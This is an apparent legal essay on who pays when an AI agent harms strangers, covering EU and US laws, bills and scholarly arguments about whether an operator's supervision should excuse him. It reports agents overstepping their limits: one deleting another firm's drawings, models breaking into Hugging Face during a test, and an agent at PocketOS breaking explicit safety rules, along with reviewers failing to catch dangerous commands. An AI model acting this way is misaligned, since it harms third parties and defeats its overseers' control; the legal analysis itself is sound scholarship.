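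### The duty to limit what the agent can do

The best reply to the architects is that other precautions were available besides human review. If people cannot reliably catch an agent's mistakes, a careful operator restricts the agent's permissions, adds an automatic check, keeps backups or gives the task to somebody else instead of relying on them. The architects then have to prove that none of these precautions would have saved the drawings, and they can hardly do that if the agent had no need to enter the engineers' folders.

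Existing law supports this reply. The Swiss court in the concrete-frame case required a safer design where inspection would not be enough, and the German court in the heifer case considered more than the fence. For American law, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) distinguishes negligent supervision of an agent from negligent selection, which covers carelessness in choosing the agent and its tasks. An operator might therefore be liable for delegating a task that nobody could supervise, even if he supervised it as well as anyone could.

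The published research strengthens the victim's case on this point. Since August 2026, a firm whose only safeguard is an employee clicking through hundreds of prompts has had good reason to doubt that safeguard. An alternative check that wrongly blocks 4 harmless acts in 1,000 is a minor nuisance, and a court might treat it much as the Austrian court treated the cheap fence in Tyrol.

The argument that an operator should have restricted an agent's permissions has limits. After any accident, somebody can name a permission that the agent could have done without, so judges must guard against hindsight. Some useful tasks also need broad powers. An agent that repairs a company's servers must be able to change them, and telling its operator to restrict it may amount to telling the operator not to use it. Not using it could be right where a mistake would be irreversible and the victims are strangers.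 But if courts reached that conclusion every time something went wrong, they would in effect be imposing strict liability. They should at least compare the agent with the person who would otherwise do the job, since technicians also delete things by mistake when they are tired.

Some harm would get past all of these precautions. In the study with 1,053 testers, the automatic check and the testers let through the same 110 dangerous commands. If no reasonable restriction on the agent would have stopped such a command either, the causation limb excuses the operator for good reason, and the victim bears the loss.

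## Laws and bills that say when an AI operator is liable

The main laws in force in Europe and the United States do not specify what supervision would excuse the architects whose agent deleted the engineers' drawings. The binding rules mostly concern manufacturers and cars. The clearest statement of how an operator must supervise is in the European Parliament's 2020 resolution, which never became law.

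American legislators are focusing mainly on developers' liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), and Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act in September 2026. Representative Lori Trahan has published a draft of the CLAIM Act. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

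| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who pays | Basis | What excuses | Who proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament resolution, high-risk systems | Proposal, never law | Operator | Strict | Force majeure | Operator |
| European Parliament resolution, other systems | Proposal, never law | Operator | Presumed fault | Careful choice, start-up, monitoring and updating | Operator |
| AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn proposal | Whoever was at fault, including operators | Fault, with help on causation | No fault, or fault that made no difference | Victim proves fault, defendant disproves causation |
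| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but these duties are postponed | Nobody, as it has no rule on damages | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Law, applies from 9 December 2026 | Manufacturer | Strict, for defects | Mainly that nobody could have discovered the defect | Victim proves the defect, manufacturer the excuse |
| German Road Traffic Act | Law | Keeper, and any driver | Strict for the keeper, presumed fault for the driver | Force majeure for the keeper, lack of fault for the driver | Keeper or driver |
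| UK Acts of 2018 and 2024 | Law, not yet fully in force | Usually the car's insurer | Strict | Mainly the victim's own carelessness | Insurer |
| California's AB 316 | Law since 1 January 2026 | Whoever is liable under existing law | Unchanged | Reasonable care, but not the AI's autonomy | Usually the victim proves carelessness |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill | Developer, and sometimes the operator | Fault, or strict for defects | For operators, using the system as intended, if the developer can pay | Victim proves the fault or defect |
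| CLAIM Act | Draft | Developer | Strict | Not reasonable care | Victim need not prove carelessness |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced bill | Operator or developer | Recklessness for operators, lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | Not being reckless, or reasonable safeguards | The person suing or prosecuting |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Proposal | Developer | Strict, for catastrophes | Not the AI's autonomy | Victim need not prove a defect |

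### The European Parliament's supervision defence

The Parliament attached a complete draft regulation to its resolution. The draft would have made operators of listed high-risk systems strictly liable, even if they had been diligent or the system had acted on its own. In return, it capped compensation at €2 million for deaths and injuries from a single operation of the system, and at €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses.

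Operators of all other systems would have had a supervision defence. To use it, an operator had to prove that he had done four things:

- chosen a suitable system for the task;
- put it into operation properly;
- monitored what it did;
- kept it reliable by regularly installing all available updates.

The operator could also escape liability if he had taken all reasonable precautions and somebody had still activated the system without his knowledge. If an outsider had tampered with the system, the operator still had to pay whenever the outsider was untraceable or had no money.

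Under the draft's preamble, a court would presume that an operator had chosen a system carefully if it was certified. It would presume that he had run the system carefully if he proved that he had regularly monitored it and told the manufacturer about possible irregularities. The care required depended on the kind of system, the right at risk, and how severe and likely the harm was.

The first three steps resemble what German courts require of employers. The fourth has no equivalent there and is too rigid. A careful firm may want to test an update for a week before using it on clients' files, but under this draft it might have lost its defence by waiting.

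The draft did not require that the failure to monitor caused the harm, so the architects could not have argued that a reviewer would have approved the deletion anyway. But it did not say how good the monitoring had to be, so a court would still have had to decide whether an employee's glance at two hundred folder names counted as monitoring.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a more modest law, the AI Liability Directive. The victim would still have to prove fault, by showing that the defendant had broken a duty of care meant to prevent that kind of harm, and that the system's output had caused the damage. But if the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would presume that it had, unless the defendant disproved this.

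For high-risk systems, the proposal specified that a victim could establish the breach by proving that the operator (the "user" in the proposal) had not followed the instructions for using or monitoring the system, had not suspended it when he should have, or had fed it irrelevant data. A court could order the operator to disclose evidence about the system, and presume a breach if he refused.

The presumption would have helped the engineers less than it seems, because a folder-tidying agent was not a high-risk system and so the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation was excessively difficult to prove. The architects could have tried to rebut it with the evidence that people approve most dangerous commands. The wording also suited failures of supervision badly, because a supervisor who looks away usually fails to stop what an agent produces rather than influencing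 it.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and withdrew it later that year. The EU therefore has no common rule on when an AI operator must compensate a stranger, and the engineers would have to rely on national law, which in most countries requires them to prove fault.

### The AI Act's duties on oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes human oversight in more detail than any of the liability texts. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, overrule that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. If a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people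 must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires operators, whom the Act calls deployers, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Operators must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, they must suspend it and tell the developer and the authorities. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

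Under Article 14, supervisors should be able to remain aware of automation bias. Such awareness may not help much, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the hidden faults despite a written warning.

Operators do not have to comply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The architects' agent is in neither group.

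Even then, the Act will not give victims a right to damages. An operator who ignores Article 26 can expect a fine. A victim could still use the breach as evidence of carelessness, and German law sometimes awards damages to a person harmed by the breach of a statute meant to protect her. It is unsettled whether Article 26 is such a statute. In the meantime, a judge could use it as a guide, much as Germany's Federal Court of Justice used the Bavarian fencing guide.

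### Manufacturers under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU has had product liability rules since 1985. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes their aim as a fair balance between consumers and producers. The 2024 revision makes clear that software, including AI, is a product.

One way a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect is to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover it, though member states may exclude that defence. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume some of this in certain situations, such as when the product obviously malfunctions during normal use or the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.

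An operator who only uses an agent is not a manufacturer, so the Directive neither makes him liable nor gives him a defence based on supervision. His supervision also does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a defect and the operator's inattention both contributed to an accident, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation.

The pedestrian who broke her hip could use these rules against the delivery robot's maker if she can show that the robot was defective. The engineering company could not use them, because only natural persons can claim and the Directive covers destroyed data only if nobody used it for professional purposes. This is a large gap, because much of the harm that office agents do will be to other firms' files.

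### Self-driving cars in Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany applies its ordinary rule for cars to self-driving ones. Under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a car that injures someone while in operation must pay unless force majeure caused the accident. Courts count only extraordinary outside events as force majeure, so a software fault does not qualify. The Act limits the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries to €5 million per accident, but doubles the limit if an automated driving function caused the harm.

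A human driver is liable too, unless he proves that he was not at fault. The Act lets him turn his attention away from the road while an automated system is driving, but he must stay alert enough to take over at once if the car signals him to or if it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the driving.

A car that needs no driver must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driving function from outside. The supervisor has to react when the car signals a problem, approve or reject manoeuvres it proposes, and contact the passengers if it stops itself for safety, but doesn't have to watch the road through a camera. A victim who sues the supervisor personally has to prove fault, but the car's keeper pays even if the supervisor did everything correctly.

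In the United Kingdom, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself to compensate the victim. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the policyholder failed to install an update that he should have known was critical to safety, the insurer must still compensate an injured stranger, but may be able to recover the money from the policyholder.

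The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds protection for the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, that person generally cannot be guilty of an offence arising from the way it drives. The protection ends if the car asks the user-in-charge to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. This is a rule of criminal law, and the insurer still compensates the victim. The government plans to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

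The 2024 Act treats a car as travelling autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. Uber's test car in Arizona, which had a safety driver, would not have qualified, and neither would a Tesla on Autopilot. This distinction is sensible because a person who has to watch the car keeps a driver's responsibilities. When a car doesn't need watching, nobody is legally expected to have been watching it, and the insurer pays regardless. Legislators have not drawn such a line for office agents, which firms often sell as autonomous while telling customers to check the results.

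### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. This rules out the argument Air Canada tried when it said its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The statute does not make anyone strictly liable. According to Humanoid Liability, a website on the law of robots, defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that the harm was unforeseeable, that the victim shares the fault, or that they took ordinary care. The architects could therefore describe their approval prompt to a California jury. They could also argue, on causation, that better supervision would have made no difference. But they could not defend themselves only by saying that the agent chose to delete the folders by itself.

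Foreseeability may cause disputes, because an operator might argue that he could not have foreseen the agent's choice, which is close to the argument the statute forbids. A court will have to tell apart evidence about what the operator could have known and a claim that the agent's independence excuses him.

Congress could also override the statute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and displace state AI laws. According to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026), an earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would have given both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and let states adopt stronger protections.

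### The AI LEAD Act's rule for deployers

The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. Developers would also be strictly liable for defects that make a system unreasonably dangerous. An operator would be liable as if he were the developer in three situations:

- He substantially modified the system, in a way that the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.
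- He intentionally misused it, contrary to its intended use, and this caused the harm.
- The developer cannot answer for the harm, for example because it is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

In the third situation the operator could claim the money back from the developer, though that right is worth little if the developer is insolvent. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss from the case an operator who neither modified nor misused the system.

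Under all of these rules, liability does not depend on how well the operator supervised. The court would dismiss the architects from the case if they used the agent as intended, even if they never looked at what it was doing. But if the developer went bankrupt, they could have to pay for the agent's defects despite having supervised it perfectly. In its official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee says the operator in that case may "stand in for a developer".

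The careless architects might still face a negligence claim under state law, because the bill would override state law only where they conflict. The architects would surely argue that the requirement to dismiss them creates such a conflict. The better reading is that this requirement covers only claims under the Act, but the drafters should have said so.

The definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that only reduce a risk, so a firm would not become liable as a developer by adding a spending limit or blocking access to other people's folders.

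Harm under the bill includes financial injury, so the engineers would not have to argue over whether deleted files are property. But the bill lists only public prosecutors, individuals and classes of individuals as able to sue, although its headings refer to harm to a "business". Read literally, it would not let the engineering company or Hugging Face sue. Strict liability would also be difficult for Hugging Face to establish, because it requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution" and at least one of the models in the July test was unreleased. These gaps matter more because the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after its enactment, even over earlier harm.

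The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee in September 2025. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. A competing bill in the U.S. Congress, the RISE Act, would instead give developers immunity for certain errors when a learned professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client. The client would then have to seek compensation mainly from the professional who relied on it.

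### The Hawley-Murphy bill on hacking by agents

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for human intruders. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its models to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge in such a case under the Act's current text.

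Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, disagrees. He thinks only the first company whose agents hacked somebody can plead ignorance, and that after three or four incidents the next one is at least "knowing". He is applying the old rule on known propensity to a criminal statute. The rule is less convincing there, because an operator can know that agents sometimes break in without knowing that this agent is breaking in now.

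Hawley and Murphy want to amend the statute. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes their proposal most fully. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to build in reasonable safeguards against it. An operator would be liable only if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) summarizes the proposal as making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

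Either way, an operator would have to do something considerably worse than supervise badly. An employee who clicks through prompts without reading them is careless, but her employer has probably not deployed the agent recklessly. A firm that switches off every safeguard after its agent has broken into a supplier's network might well have been reckless. The general law of negligence would still cover ordinary failures of oversight.

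It is unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that they had. The same day, Roll Call described the bill as upcoming, and a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they had announced plans to introduce it.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm proposed going further. According to LaCasse, he recommended making both developers and deployers strictly liable if an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury, and giving victims a right to sue over attacks by agents. Under the first proposal, an operator whose agent shut down a hospital's systems and killed a patient could not defend itself by showing that it had supervised the agent.

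### Drafts that make developers pay despite reasonable care

Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft in October 2026. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, and Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that third parties could sue them more easily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also argued that the creators of AI should be liable for what they build. Ferguson's remark about the man who wielded the hammer suggests that someone else should be liable, so two senior officials appointed by the same president seem to disagree.

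The Future of Life Institute's model bill is stricter but much narrower. It covers only catastrophes, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over twelve months. The developer of a frontier model, one of the most powerful general-purpose systems, would be strictly liable and could not plead that the model "acted on its own". A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release.

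The bill exempts operators and end users from this strict liability and cancels contracts that would make them reimburse the developer. It leaves existing negligence claims in place, so an operator who supervised a system badly could still be sued. The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold is easy to apply, but developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below it.

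The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in a second model bill, on product liability, that developers alone control design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms, while deployers can do little to test or fix the AI model. This is mostly true of the model itself but less true of the accident at the architects' office, because the architects decided which folders the agent could open.

### Which texts define adequate oversight

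Only three of these texts describe oversight in any detail. The Parliament's draft lists tasks that an operator must complete. The AI Act specifies what supervisors must be able to do and what kind of people they must be. German traffic law specifies which signals the supervisor must respond to, which is the most practical approach for a machine that acts faster than people can watch it. But this works only if the machine can detect its own problems. The architects' agent asked for approval but did not show who owned the folders.

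None of the three sets a target for results, such as the share of harmful acts that a reviewer must catch, so a firm could follow every step and still have reviewers who approve almost everything.

The American texts leave the standard to judges and juries. AB 316 still lets defendants argue that they took ordinary care but does not define ordinary care, and Hawley and Murphy refer to "reasonable" safeguards. A one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee describes the AI LEAD Act's lack of rules on how companies must develop their systems as an advantage. This leaves room for new methods, but operators will learn what was reasonable only after somebody has sued.

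MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some US states propose joint liability for developers and deployers, while others offer a safe harbour to companies that follow recognised practices, such as the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. That framework is a general method for identifying and managing risks, so a firm could follow it faithfully and still show its employees an approval prompt that nobody can use. A safe harbour for agents would need more specific conditions, like those in the safe harbour for American brokers.

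Another Senate bill, S. 5051, would have NIST find or develop standards for giving an agent limited authority, withdrawing that authority, and checking afterwards what the agent did. The resulting records could help a court see what the user had authorised. But the bill leaves open who pays if an agent misunderstands an ambiguous instruction or exceeds its authority through a software error, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out. The firm gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive one than expected.

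## Arguments for and against excusing an AI operator who supervised

No current law settles whether good supervision should excuse the architects whose agent deleted the engineers' drawings. Some scholars would make operators pay no matter how well they supervised, while others would protect operators who took certain precautions. Several German writers think that the law on animals is the wrong starting point and that the developer should usually pay.

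### Supervision should never excuse the operator

The argument for this view combines an old point about risk and profit with two newer theories:

1. Even the best supervision leaves some risk that an autonomous system will harm a stranger.
2. The operator chose to run the system and profits from it.
3. The system cannot pay damages, so the person it works for should pay, as an employer does for an employee.
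4. Handing a task that calls for human care to a device that cannot care is a wrong to the people it injures, even if it was a reasonable thing to do.
5. Good supervision should therefore never excuse the operator.

The comparison with employers comes from Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). She uses "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts for another person, the principal. She describes an AI system as a "judgment-proof" agent, meaning that there is no point in suing it, so she would make its human principal strictly liable under *respondeat superior*, the American name for an employer's vicarious liability. She also considers comparisons with products, animals, slaves and "electronic persons", but thinks that under all of them the court has to find a human owner, keeper or guardian who can be liable, because the system cannot be.

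The idea that delegation can be a wrong in itself comes from *Just Strict Liability* (Tilley, 2022). Tilley argues that tort law requires people to notice others around them, judge what they are likely to do and adapt in time to avoid hurting them. A cyclist who sees a child at the kerb, for example, slows down because the child might run out. She argues that an algorithm, like dynamite, cannot do this. Someone who uses either in place of his own attention gives up the ability to care for the people it might hurt. In her view, he owes compensation to anyone it injures, even if using it is cheap and usually safe.

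Hardly anyone disputes that some risk remains (premise 1). Mayrhofer agrees that nobody can fully control an autonomous system, but she points out that the danger depends on what the system does and where. She would reserve strict liability for special dangers. An agent that renames holiday photographs also leaves some risk, but it seems excessive to hold its operator strictly liable, like a circus that keeps elephants. A supporter of strict liability can answer that the rule costs such an operator very little, because he pays only if something goes wrong.

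The point about choice and profit (premise 2) also applies to the developer, which designed the system and charges for it. Lior accepts that the definition of a principal may vary and would hold "those in control" liable. That supports making some human pay, but does not show that the operator should. Mayrhofer adds that most people both benefit and suffer from new technology over their lives. That does little for the engineers, who gained nothing from the architects' tidy folders.

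The employer comparison (premise 3) is imperfect because an employer pays only when an employee commits a wrong, and an AI system cannot commit one. If Lior's rule covers every injury that a system causes, it is harsher than the rule for employers, and the comparison alone cannot justify it. The result also depends on the country, since treating the architects like a German employer would give them a supervision defence.

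One way to close the gap is to hold the operator liable whenever a human would have been liable for the same act. Mayrhofer discusses such a proposal by Hanisch and objects that it could discourage operators from adopting safer machines. Suppose a system recognises tumours correctly in 92.4 per cent of cases and doctors do worse. The system will still miss some tumours that a careful doctor would have found, and the hospital would have to compensate those patients. It will also find tumours that even a careful doctor would have missed, but this does not reduce the damages the hospital pays, because it would not have owed those patients anything. The hospital could therefore pay more in damages even though fewer patients came to harm. The effect may be smaller than Mayrhofer fears, because the hospital also stops paying for careless mistakes that its doctors no longer make.

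Tilley's theory (premise 4) may cover too much. People have long handed tasks to machines that cannot care about anyone, such as lifts and traffic lights, and few would call this a wrong. She names community acceptance as a limit, but if that means strict liability ends once people are used to a machine, this limit could work much like the American exception for activities in common usage, and office agents might soon fall outside the theory.

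She also does not conclude that supervision should *never* excuse an operator. She would apply ordinary negligence when AI only assists a person who keeps ultimate control, as in a car with driver assistance, and strict liability when the AI replaces that person, as in a driverless car. On her view, good supervision can therefore still help an operator, but only if the supervisor really is in control. An employee who approves two hundred deletions without knowing whose folders they are is probably not in control.

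### Proven supervision should excuse the operator

The opposing argument starts from the German rule on working animals:

1. Useful AI systems resemble working animals, because the public benefits from them and their operators can control them fairly well.
2. Nobody can foresee everything an autonomous system will do, so operators need a standard of care that they can meet without such foresight.
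3. Legislators can set such a standard by listing specific precautions.
4. An operator who proves that he took them should not have to pay, at least unless the victim proves that he was careless in some other way.

Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), does not rely on animals, but he has worked out such a list. He writes about robots in a broad sense that includes chatbots and other software. Their designers want them to find solutions that nobody programmed, which makes it difficult for a court to say afterwards what a careful person would have done. Under strict liability, he argues, people would have to pay for risks that they were in no better position to assess than anyone else. He therefore proposes "quasi-safe harbors" with three conditions:

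- *Monitoring.* The designer or operator uses tools that raise an alarm when the robot behaves unexpectedly, and then warns potential victims. The monitoring must not expose personal data about the people whom the robot meets.
- *Emergency brakes.* The designer builds in a way to shut the robot down or switch off its intelligence. If the manufacturer or operator is monitoring the robot, it may have to do this remotely.
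- *Support and patching.* The designer uses what the monitoring reveals to recall robots and repair them where possible.

Under Rachum-Twaig's proposal, each duty falls on whoever is best placed to carry it out. If that person fails, the court presumes negligence. If they meet the conditions, product liability and similar special rules no longer apply, and the victim has to prove ordinary negligence. The proposal covers only harm that existing law cannot deal with because the robot's behaviour was unforeseeable or no human acted.

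Rachum-Twaig's proposal protects the operator less than the German supervision defence does. A farmer who proves proper care is not liable, but an operator who meets Rachum-Twaig's conditions can still be liable if the victim proves some other carelessness. The proposal is harder on victims in one way, because they lose their product liability claim against a manufacturer that met the conditions. The EU has since moved in the opposite direction by extending strict product liability to software.

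The resemblance to working animals (premise 1) is easier to defend for some agents than for others. People have kept cattle for thousands of years and know roughly how they behave. Mayrhofer notes that people have no comparable experience with many technical systems, and that a system that keeps learning may respond differently to the same situation tomorrow. An agent that can open only a few folders may still be easier to control than a bull, but this is much harder to claim for an agent that can run programs anywhere on the internet.

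A supporter of strict liability would reply to premise 2 that an operator does not need an achievable standard, because he can decide for himself which precautions are worth taking and pay for the harm that remains. Rachum-Twaig also weakens his own case by acknowledging that an operator who monitors a robot may come to understand its risks better than the victim does, and that this could justify strict liability. More effective monitoring weakens the operator's complaint that he could not have known the risks.

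The list of precautions (premise 3) needs updating. Monitoring for unusual behaviour would probably not have saved the engineers' drawings, because deleting folders is normal for a tidying agent. An emergency brake helps little when the agent finishes in nine seconds, as the one at PocketOS did. The list omits limits on what the agent can access, although the experiments on human oversight suggest that such limits work better than watching. A legislator who adopted these safe harbours today should add a fourth condition, that the operator gave the system no more access than its task required.

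Hawthorne and Weil doubt that negligence law reaches careful operators, which bears on the conclusion (premise 4). A victim sent back to negligence law gets no compensation if the operator did everything a careful person would do. Rachum-Twaig's best reply is that the monitoring would produce evidence to help victims prove that an operator was careless, but this does not help the victim of a careful operator.

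Supporters of the supervision defence have to accept this result, since the defence is meant to excuse careful people. It is easier to accept when the harm is a scratched car than when it is a break-in at a company that had nothing to do with the agent. But neither doubt shows that the operator should pay, because a rule that made the developer pay would answer both.

### The human who takes the blame

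A supervision defence gives firms a reason to employ a supervisor, even one who cannot prevent harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and returned control to the pilots.

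After the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, although the accident investigators also blamed Uber. The case partly supports the view that supervisors are made scapegoats, but the driver had been looking away from the road. Whether a blamed supervisor is a scapegoat depends on whether that person had enough time, information and power to prevent the harm.

How far a firm can avoid damages by blaming its supervisor depends on the country's rule on employers' liability. In England and the United States, the architects would gain nothing by blaming the employee who approved the deletion, because they would have to pay for her carelessness. In Germany, they could avoid liability by proving that they had taken care themselves, which would leave the victim with a claim against an office worker. Elish's worry is therefore most serious in countries that allow this defence.

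A legislator could treat the supervisor's lapse as the operator's own. The operator would then have to prove both that it chose and trained the supervisor properly and that she did the job properly. Tilley's distinction between assisting and replacing a person needs a similar safeguard, because otherwise a firm could escape strict liability by paying somebody to sit in front of a screen.

### The comparison with animals fails

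The third argument accepts that the law should sometimes excuse a careful operator, but its supporters do not think that the rules on animals can show when:

1. The keeper of an animal is usually the only person who controls it and the one who knows it best, and it has no manufacturer whom the victim could sue.
2. An AI system has a developer, who usually understands it better than the operator and has more influence over how safe it is.
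3. Liability should depend on control of the risk.
4. Courts should therefore look mainly to the developer, and should make an operator prove that he took care only if he had real control in the particular case.

In *Robot Liability* (2018), Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law in Berlin, argues for focusing on developers through product liability. He opposes giving robots legal personality for now, because it would shift the cost of accidents from the manufacturers who design the algorithms to the people who use them. He thinks legal personality would be useful only once hardware and software commonly come from different companies. The victim could then claim from the robot's insurer, which would have to work out whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the user was responsible.

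In slides for a German Ethics Council event, Wagner (2019) rejects extending the rule on animals to robots. He raises the alternative of treating a robot as a "digital" employee but leaves the question open. For now, he says, users are liable only for breaching their own duties, which include starting the robot up carefully after extensive tests, maintaining it and monitoring it. In his example of a care robot, the user must also instruct the people in its care.

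Many German writers want to apply the rule on employees to AI, and Mayrhofer notes that a national congress of lawyers passed similar resolutions in 2022. She rejects this comparison and the one with working animals. She also considers the German rule on buildings, which makes the possessor prove that he took care if a defect caused part of the building to collapse. A similar rule for AI would spare the victim from finding out whether a fault began with the developer or the operator. But Mayrhofer thinks an operator may normally trust the developer to supply a sound product, so a defect is weak evidence that the operator was careless.

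With ordinary machines, Mayrhofer would generally presume that the user was careless, unless the machine was defective when the manufacturer supplied it. With autonomous systems, she would shift the burden of proof only to an operator who had enough control. She would consider whether he could give the system exact instructions, train it further or check its decisions before they took effect. She would also consider how well he could predict its behaviour, how much harm it could do and whether he was an expert. If many people train the same system, as when a chatbot picks up insults from the public, each of them is less likely to be to blame.

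Mayrhofer also proposes that a business using an autonomous system should have to pay when the victim has a claim against the developer but cannot identify it, reach it or get any money from it. The business would be excused if it proved that it had taken proper care to prevent this. The AI LEAD Act has a similar rule on insolvent developers, but without the excuse. An operator could qualify for the excuse by choosing a reputable developer with enough money or insurance, however badly he supervised the system himself.

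Several people may control different parts of the same risk, so *control of the risk* (premise 3) is not as simple a test as it sounds. *Liability for robots I* (2021) considers robots that a human operator partly controls and finds no general formula for liability when they cause accidents. Its companion paper proposes a mixture of negligence rules and strict liability for manufacturers. Wagner's condition for changing course may also now be met for office agents, since one company often supplies the model and another supplies the program that runs it.

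Deciding case by case also makes it hard for both sides to plan. The architects may not know until the trial whether they have to prove that they took care, yet they need to keep the evidence from the start. The engineers cannot easily decide whether to sue. A statutory rule that professional operators must always prove that they took care would be clearer, and Mayrhofer reports that Zech favours something close to it.

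### Four differences between agents and animals

Opponents of the comparison are right that agents differ from animals. Whether those differences should help the operator is another matter.

*Somebody else designs and updates the agent.* A breeder can influence a puppy's temperament but, unlike a software developer, cannot alter the product overnight after selling it. Wagner (2025), in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, explains that the new EU directive relaxes the old focus on the moment of sale because manufacturers now keep control of their products afterwards. Mayrhofer makes a related point about ancient Rome, where owners were liable for harm done by their slaves. As with an animal, there was no manufacturer to sue, yet even then the owner could hand over the slave instead of paying.

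This is a good reason to hold developers liable, but not to excuse operators. Carmakers also update the software in modern cars, yet German law still makes the keeper of a car strictly liable. The victim can claim from the keeper without finding out whether the brakes or the driver failed. Engineers whose drawings disappear would also find it easier to sue the architects they know than a developer they have never dealt with.

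A farmer gets to know a cow by watching her, and the main reason for putting the burden of proof on an animal's keeper is that he has the best evidence. That reason often doesn't apply to an operator when the fault is in the model. He may watch his agent for a year without seeing a fault that the developer already knows about from other customers who run copies of the same model. The reason still applies to decisions the operator made himself, such as which folders the agent could open. A court could reasonably divide the burden this way, requiring the operator to prove that he chose the permissions carefully and the developer to explain the model.

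Shared faults also make a clean record weaker evidence of safety. In the cases on cows, the farmer often won because the herd had been calm. But an agent that has never deleted the wrong folder in one office may have done so in fifty others.

*Agents follow instructions.* The architects can tell their agent never to touch another firm's files, and most of the time it will obey, whereas a farmer cannot tell his cows to leave walkers with dogs alone. The architects therefore have more control than an animal's keeper, which makes an ambiguous order harder to excuse. But the agent at PocketOS broke explicit safety rules, so a well-written prompt does not by itself prove adequate supervision.

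An agent that can take instructions looks more like an employee, which supports Lior's view. Mayrhofer answers that an employer can question an employee and draw on a lifetime of experience with other people. An operator can question an agent too, but the agent's account of its own work may be wrong.

*Much of the harm is purely financial.* The German rule on animals covers death, personal injury and property damage. Animals rarely cause other losses directly, but agents can delete files, send money to the wrong account or publish a false accusation. Rachum-Twaig similarly objects that American product liability mostly leaves out privacy violations, purely economic harm and the loss of critical services. Two of Tilley's three examples, defamation by a robot journalist and a wrongful arrest after a false face match, would also fall outside the ordinary rules on animals.

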